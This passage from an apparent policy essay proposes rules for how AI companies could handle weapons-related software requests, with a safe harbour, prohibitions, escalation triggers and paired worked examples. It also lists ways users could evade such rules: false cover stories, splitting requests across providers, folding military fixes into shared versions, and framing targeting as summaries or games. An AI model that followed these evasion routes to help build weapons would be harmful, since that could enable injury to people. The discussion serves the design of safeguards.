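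An exemption for defensive weapons would be hard to apply. OpenAI rejects a line between offence and defence because the same capability can be either, depending on its purpose and context. The contract framework has a much narrower exemption, for automated defences against incoming weapons or munitions. A reviewer can check this exemption more easily because it depends on what the system shoots at.

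The objection is still partly valid. A volunteer workshop that builds interceptors for Ukrainian units may have a strong moral case but no government contract, so a default refusal would shut it out. Other critics want companies to refuse governments as well. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) argues that, for the foreseeable future, language models should probably be "nowhere near a targeting decision loop". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) takes the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's red lines as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

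### Won't people lie about their purpose?

Anyone who knows that a decision depends on purpose can claim an innocent purpose. The user in Anthropic's torpedo case posed as an American defence supplier. Gupta and Reddie accept that intent is hard to prove, so their definition also covers capability.

A company can answer this by refusing when a user says a program is for a missile, but checking a claim that it is for a farm against the code, the test data and later requests. Lying also limits the help a user can get. Someone who has claimed to build crop drones can't ask why a rocket missed without exposing the lie, and has to remove every revealing label and error log before sharing a file. If the company discovers the lie, it has stronger grounds for closing the account, even if it never learns what the program was for.

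A single request for a tracker needs no cover story, so there is no lie to discover.

### A combined rule

The best rule would take its prohibitions from function and integration, use purpose as evidence, and keep identity checks for the few requests that need them. It could begin with a safe harbour:

> You may write software for perception, tracking, navigation, control and collision avoidance in unarmed machines, including those that follow, approach or catch moving objects. You may write software that releases cargo, rescue equipment, water or farm products. You may also write games, and software that recognises military equipment for journalism, research, humanitarian work or mine clearance. These permissions end if you know, or have good reason to believe, that the software is for a real weapon.

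"Good reason to believe" should include facts that would make a reasonable person ask questions, as it does in the contract framework. Otherwise a user could stay within the safe harbour by not asking an obvious question.

The prohibitions would apply whether the model writes the software or runs as part of it. Users may not use the model to:

1. choose, rank or recommend people, vehicles or places for attack, even if a person approves each one;
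2. aim a weapon, or decide or time its firing, release or detonation;
3. increase the damage a weapon does;
4. guide a weapon or an armed vehicle, or adapt any other software to one.

A weapon would mean a firearm, a munition or any other device built or converted to injure people, or to destroy things without their owner's consent. The consent condition excludes the weeding robot, since the farmer owns the weeds.

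Some requests would lead to a closer look instead of an automatic refusal:

- a signal that fires, releases or detonates something the user hasn't identified;
- recognition of military equipment in a live picture that also steers a machine;
- a device that aims at people, or at vehicles or aircraft belonging to someone else;
- tests against decoys or deliberate evasion.

The model could first ask what the device is and who will operate it. A student could answer in a minute, and only an unconvincing answer would require human review or proof of identity. Limiting checks to these requests would also reduce false alarms.

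The rule also needs to say how to handle ambiguous cases. The contract framework treats them as covered, which makes sense for a government buying targeting software. For the public, the default should depend on what is unclear. The company should refuse if nobody can establish what a firing signal fires, but help if the only doubt is whether an ordinary tracker might one day be used in a weapon.

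Worked examples would make the rule easier to predict, especially in pairs that differ by one fact.

| Allowed | The fact that changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A drone drops a life ring beside a swimmer | It drops a grenade | Refused: times a weapon's release |
| A detector counts wrecked tanks in old photographs | It recommends which tank to strike | Refused: recommends a target |
| A robot finds its way through a mine without GPS | The user says the code will steer a missile | Refused: guides a weapon |
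| A water jet scares pigeons off a crop | The same mount will aim a rifle | Refused: aims a weapon |
| A tracker triggers a camera flash | The user won't say what it triggers | Refused until the user answers |
| A farm-drone maker fixes a fault for all its customers | The fix is only for an army's armed version | Refused: adapts software to a weapon |

New cases would add to the list. OpenAI expects its decisions about government partners to build up into "case law", but it promises to share these precedents only within the company. Outside engineers could better predict future decisions if companies published anonymised versions. Governments that need a prohibited function could still negotiate for it, and their contract should name the function so that classifiers and reviewers can apply that exact exception.

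### What would still get through?

A person who asks for a tracker without mentioning a weapon would get the code. So would a person who asks one company for the tracker and another for the autopilot.

The farm-drone example also has a loophole, because a manufacturer with military customers could put every improvement into the shared version and describe none of them as military. Refusing all such improvements would close the loophole, but it would also deny them to farmers whenever an army bought the same drone.

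Target selection can also look like ordinary analysis. An officer might ask a model to summarise a hundred reports of vehicle movements, then rank the targets in another program. Shoker and Dorsey argue that evaluations of military targeting should cover the whole system, including its data, its operators and the speed at which they work, but a company that sees only the summaries cannot do this.

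An exemption for games is probably the hardest to police. A turret in a video game has to choose a target, aim and fire, and a ban on such code would affect thousands of harmless developers. But engineers also test real weapons software in simulators, so a reviewer who sees an unmarked simulated drone may be unable to tell whether the user is building a game or a weapon.
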